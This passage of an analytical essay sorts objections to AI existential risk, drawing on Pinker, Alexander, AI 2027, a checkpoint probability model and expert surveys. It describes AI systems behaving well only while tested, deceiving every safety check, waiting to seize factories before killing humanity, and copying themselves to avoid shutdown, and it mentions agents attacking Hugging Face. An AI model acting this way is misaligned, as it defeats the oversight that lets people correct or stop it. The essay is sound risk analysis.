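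### Motives and mistakes

Pinker's older objections are more about goals. In *Enlightenment Now* he argued that fear of a badly instructed superintelligence is self-refuting. The scenario works only if people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and if the machine can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people want.

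Pinker's complaint about the machine resembles Melanie Mitchell's and Richard Loosemore's and has the same weakness, since a machine can understand what people want and still pursue something else. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can adopt goals its builders never intended, which is a claim about its goals, not its understanding. Alexander and Pinker therefore disagree about whether a superintelligence would have acceptable goals, but Pinker's argument doesn't address why Alexander thinks it might not.

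The objection about the builders is more promising, since developers do test their models. But a model that detects a test can behave well until the test ends. We also cannot assume that developers will always be careful. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face in the summer.

In the 2022 debate, Pinker also mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers discussing *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* were dismayed that he seemed unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

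Four years later, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), the page for a podcast interview with Pinker on 27 November, asks nearly the same question, whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Bostrom could answer no and still be worried, because he thinks power would often be useful to a machine with other goals. Thorstad and Gallow have answered that claim much more directly than Pinker has.

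### Who keeps the machines running?

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), the long answer from November, opens with the passage from *AI 2027* in which humanity dies. A superintelligence first waits until people believe the alignment problem has been solved. It cures most diseases and ends poverty while covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides people are in the way and kills them with a dozen biological weapons.

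According to Robbins, Pinker thinks the machines' reliance on chips and electricity made by people protects against such an ending, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of those supplies. Both are discussing the same premise, that a superintelligence could succeed against human opposition. Pinker's argument would apply to a machine with any goal, because a machine that aimed to keep running would be making a mistake if it killed the people who run the power stations.

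Pinker's argument holds as long as the machine depends on people. *AI 2027* accounts for this by having its superintelligence wait until it has its own factories and solar panels. Pinker therefore needs to show that people would refuse to automate chip plants and power stations, or would keep some means of stopping them. People have strong commercial reasons to automate both. But each new plant takes time and needs somebody's permission, so people would have more chances to object than if the danger came from software alone. Dependence also doesn't stop a machine from threatening or controlling people, just as slave owners controlled the people whose work they depended on completely.

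Pinker and Alexander also disagree about remedies. Robbins reports that both want regulation and neither wants a ban, but then describes Alexander as seeing two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one in which the world permanently bans minds smarter than ours. Alexander also wants limits on computing power, which would delay superintelligence. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they do. Liability can work well for accidents that leave somebody able to sue, but nobody could sue after extinction, so the proposal makes most sense if Pinker is right that extinction is far-fetched.

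### The odds

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". This objects to the number, not to any premise behind it. Even if Alexander has no good basis for his estimate, it doesn't follow that the true figure is lower. Pinker would need other evidence to call the scenario preposterous, since that is also a judgement about probability.

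Pinker, writing about six weeks before the start of 2027, also notes that *AI 2027* had that year as its "modal (most likely) year" when it was published, although its medians were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the remaining 45 per cent spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that superintelligence will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

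*AI 2027* sets the killing in 2030, so its modal year, 2027, can't be a forecast of when everyone dies. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, people should expect it to arrive later, but they will have learned little about what it would do.

### Objections to the people giving the warning

Pinker sometimes objects to how people worried about AI reason. In a statement quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused them of starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding one dubious assumption after another, without learning from fields such as evolutionary biology or the history of technology. A conclusion that depends on a long chain of doubtful steps is improbable if every step is necessary. But to estimate how improbable it is, a critic has to say which steps are doubtful, and the objection then becomes one about whether superintelligence will arrive, what goals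 it will have, or whether it will be dangerous.

Pinker also thinks that warnings of doom do harm by making people give up. On his website, he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and their loved ones. The survey can't show that the warnings caused this attitude, because gloomy people may be more inclined to believe warnings. Even if they did, the danger would be no smaller, though there would be reason to speak about it carefully.

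Others accuse people who warn about AI of having something to gain. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that the debate is also a contest over power and resources. In December 2025, *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticised technology's "prophets" for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The accusations became cruder in September 2026. According to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), a widely shared resignation was followed by a wave of Twitter posts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston replies that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting this story for reasons of their own, but accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

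*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander points out that some company leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion of the subject in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Other people were willing to give up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked two million dollars in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it.

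This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but they could still be wrong. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth three billion dollars. That is no better an argument against LeCun than the plot theory is against Amodei.

### Three popular arguments

Critics other than Pinker also combine objections with different targets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs three arguments that are common in the press. The *distraction argument* is that talk of extinction takes attention from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. The *argument from human frailty* is that the real danger comes from what flawed people do with AI. The *checkpoints for intervention argument* is that people will have many chances to step in before AI becomes an existential threat.

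The distraction argument is about priorities, so a person could accept all the premises and still think that the subject gets too much attention. But the argument also claims that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from immediate harms, and Hoes and Gilardi tested part of that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, so distraction could still occur where time or money is fixed, as in a legislature's timetable or a research budget.

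If the argument from human frailty succeeds, less of the risk comes from machines with bad goals and more comes from people whose machines do what they intended. Robbins's Rand makes this point when she calls the machine "a mirror to man". The total risk might fall, but it could also rise, as Nielsen's argument and the work on AI-enabled coups suggest.

The checkpoints argument is an objection to danger, and partly one to bad goals, since people could use the opportunities to correct a machine as well as to stop it. Suppose there are ten checkpoints, each with a 0.3 chance of catching a dangerous machine. If they work independently, the chance that the machine gets past all of them is

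0.7^10 ≈ 0.028

Ten rather poor checks would then provide good protection. But suppose there is also a 0.2 chance that the machine is able to deceive every check. The chance that it gets through becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028 ≈ 0.22

Adding more checks of the same kind would hardly help, because nearly all the risk now comes from every check failing at once. Checks that don't depend on the machine's behaviour, such as limits on its access to factories, would be more useful. People also have to recognise a checkpoint when they reach it. METR was unsure whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, which suggests this may be hard.

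### A longer catalogue

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected many more objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) and grouped them under headings such as technical, ethical and biased. His grouping separates styles of argument, but it puts the claim that superintelligence is impossible under the same heading as the claim that people could always switch it off. The table sorts some of his examples by target instead.

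| Objection | Target |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is impossible | Arrival |
| It is too far away to worry about | Arrival |
| A machine that clever wouldn't make stupid mistakes | Bad goals |
| Greater intelligence brings benevolence | Bad goals |
| People can always switch it off | Danger |
| It has no body, so it can't hurt anyone | Danger |
| It will be only a tool | Danger |
| If machines are better than people, they should win | Whether the outcome would be bad |
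| Machines can't be conscious | None |
| The people giving the warning aren't experts | None |

Unusually, the objection that machines should win accepts the argument up to the loss of human control and denies only Carlsmith's last premise, that this loss would be a catastrophe. The objection about consciousness does not challenge any part of the argument, because a superintelligence could beat people without being conscious, as a chess program can.

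Yampolskiy, who is very worried about AI, compares this scepticism to other kinds of scientific scepticism and looks for its causes, including researchers' interest in continuing their work. That cause attributes scepticism to self-interest, much as the corporate plot theory does with concern about AI. Such motives may explain why some people find an objection attractive, but they can't show whether it is correct.

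Critics can also target the right premise but refute only one version of it. In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (Kornetzke, 2026), a blogger supposes that a superintelligence exists, has goals incompatible with ours and regards people as a threat. He asks why it would exterminate them when it could negotiate, move to another part of the solar system, manipulate people or make itself impossible to control. This is a fair objection to treating extinction as inevitable, but only some of these alternatives would leave people in charge. A machine that permanently manipulated everyone, or that nobody could ever control again, might well be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

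### What the surveys measure

Surveys of experts could in principle show which premises people dispute. In the largest survey Alexander discusses, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers in 2024. All had presented work at major conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. 72 per cent wanted research to put more emphasis on AI safety.

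These results make it hard to dismiss the worry as peculiar to a few companies or bloggers. But a single probability of catastrophe combines all the premises. One researcher might think superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of arriving and a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Another might be certain that it will arrive but give it only a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Both would answer 10 per cent. If they learned that superintelligence was definitely coming, the first researcher's answer would rise to 50 per cent and the second's would stay the same. The question also doesn't distinguish catastrophes caused by machines that escape control from those caused by people who use obedient machines to take power.

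For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and what they thought of common objections. Over three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

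The division between people who see AI as an uncontrollable agent and people who see it as a tool is mostly about danger, but each side still combines different premises. An agent might be uncontrollable because it has its own goals, because it is too powerful to stop, or both. A person who calls AI a tool may mean that it won't have goals, or that it will have the goals its makers choose.

Only 21 per cent of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the argument, as the readers dismayed by Pinker assumed. But their lack of worry could also explain the unfamiliarity, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject, and people who find an argument unconvincing early on tend not to learn its terms.

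The Forecasting Research Institute tested more directly whether ignorance explains the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people in two groups, concerned AI experts and sceptics who were mainly forecasters with excellent records. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other after they worked through their disagreements together. The study is too small to show what experts in general think, but it does show that informed people can discuss the arguments at length and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

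The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Sceptics whose views would barely change if a machine could do all this presumably doubt a later step in the argument, such as whether its goals would lead it to use these abilities or whether it could overcome organised opposition.

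The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including large falls in population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. This suggests that many of the sceptics accepted that AI could eventually do enormous harm, but doubted that the harm would come soon or include extinction. Because the question changed both the period and the outcomes, the figures can't show which change mattered more.

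None of the three surveys identifies which premise people dispute. To do that, researchers would have to ask for a separate probability for each premise, as Carlsmith did in making his own estimate. Two people who both gave a total of 10 per cent could then see whether they agreed on the individual premises.

### When critics name the premise

*Wizards and prophets of AI* suggests that the deepest disagreement is about how much anyone can know. People who think they understand the nature of intelligence are willing to predict what a superintelligence would do, while others think the subject is too poorly understood for confident predictions. The second view fits Pinker's complaint about chains of abstract reasoning. It fits less well with his confidence that the scenarios are preposterous, since people who are deeply uncertain should hesitate to dismiss a danger as well as to announce one.

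According to the same essay, Scott Aaronson puts the risk at under 2 per cent. In 2022 he and Alexander both expected language models to keep improving, so his low estimate can't have come from doubting that AI would advance. In a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had and that the least he could do was update. He added that he would be debating Soares that weekend about the orthogonality thesis.
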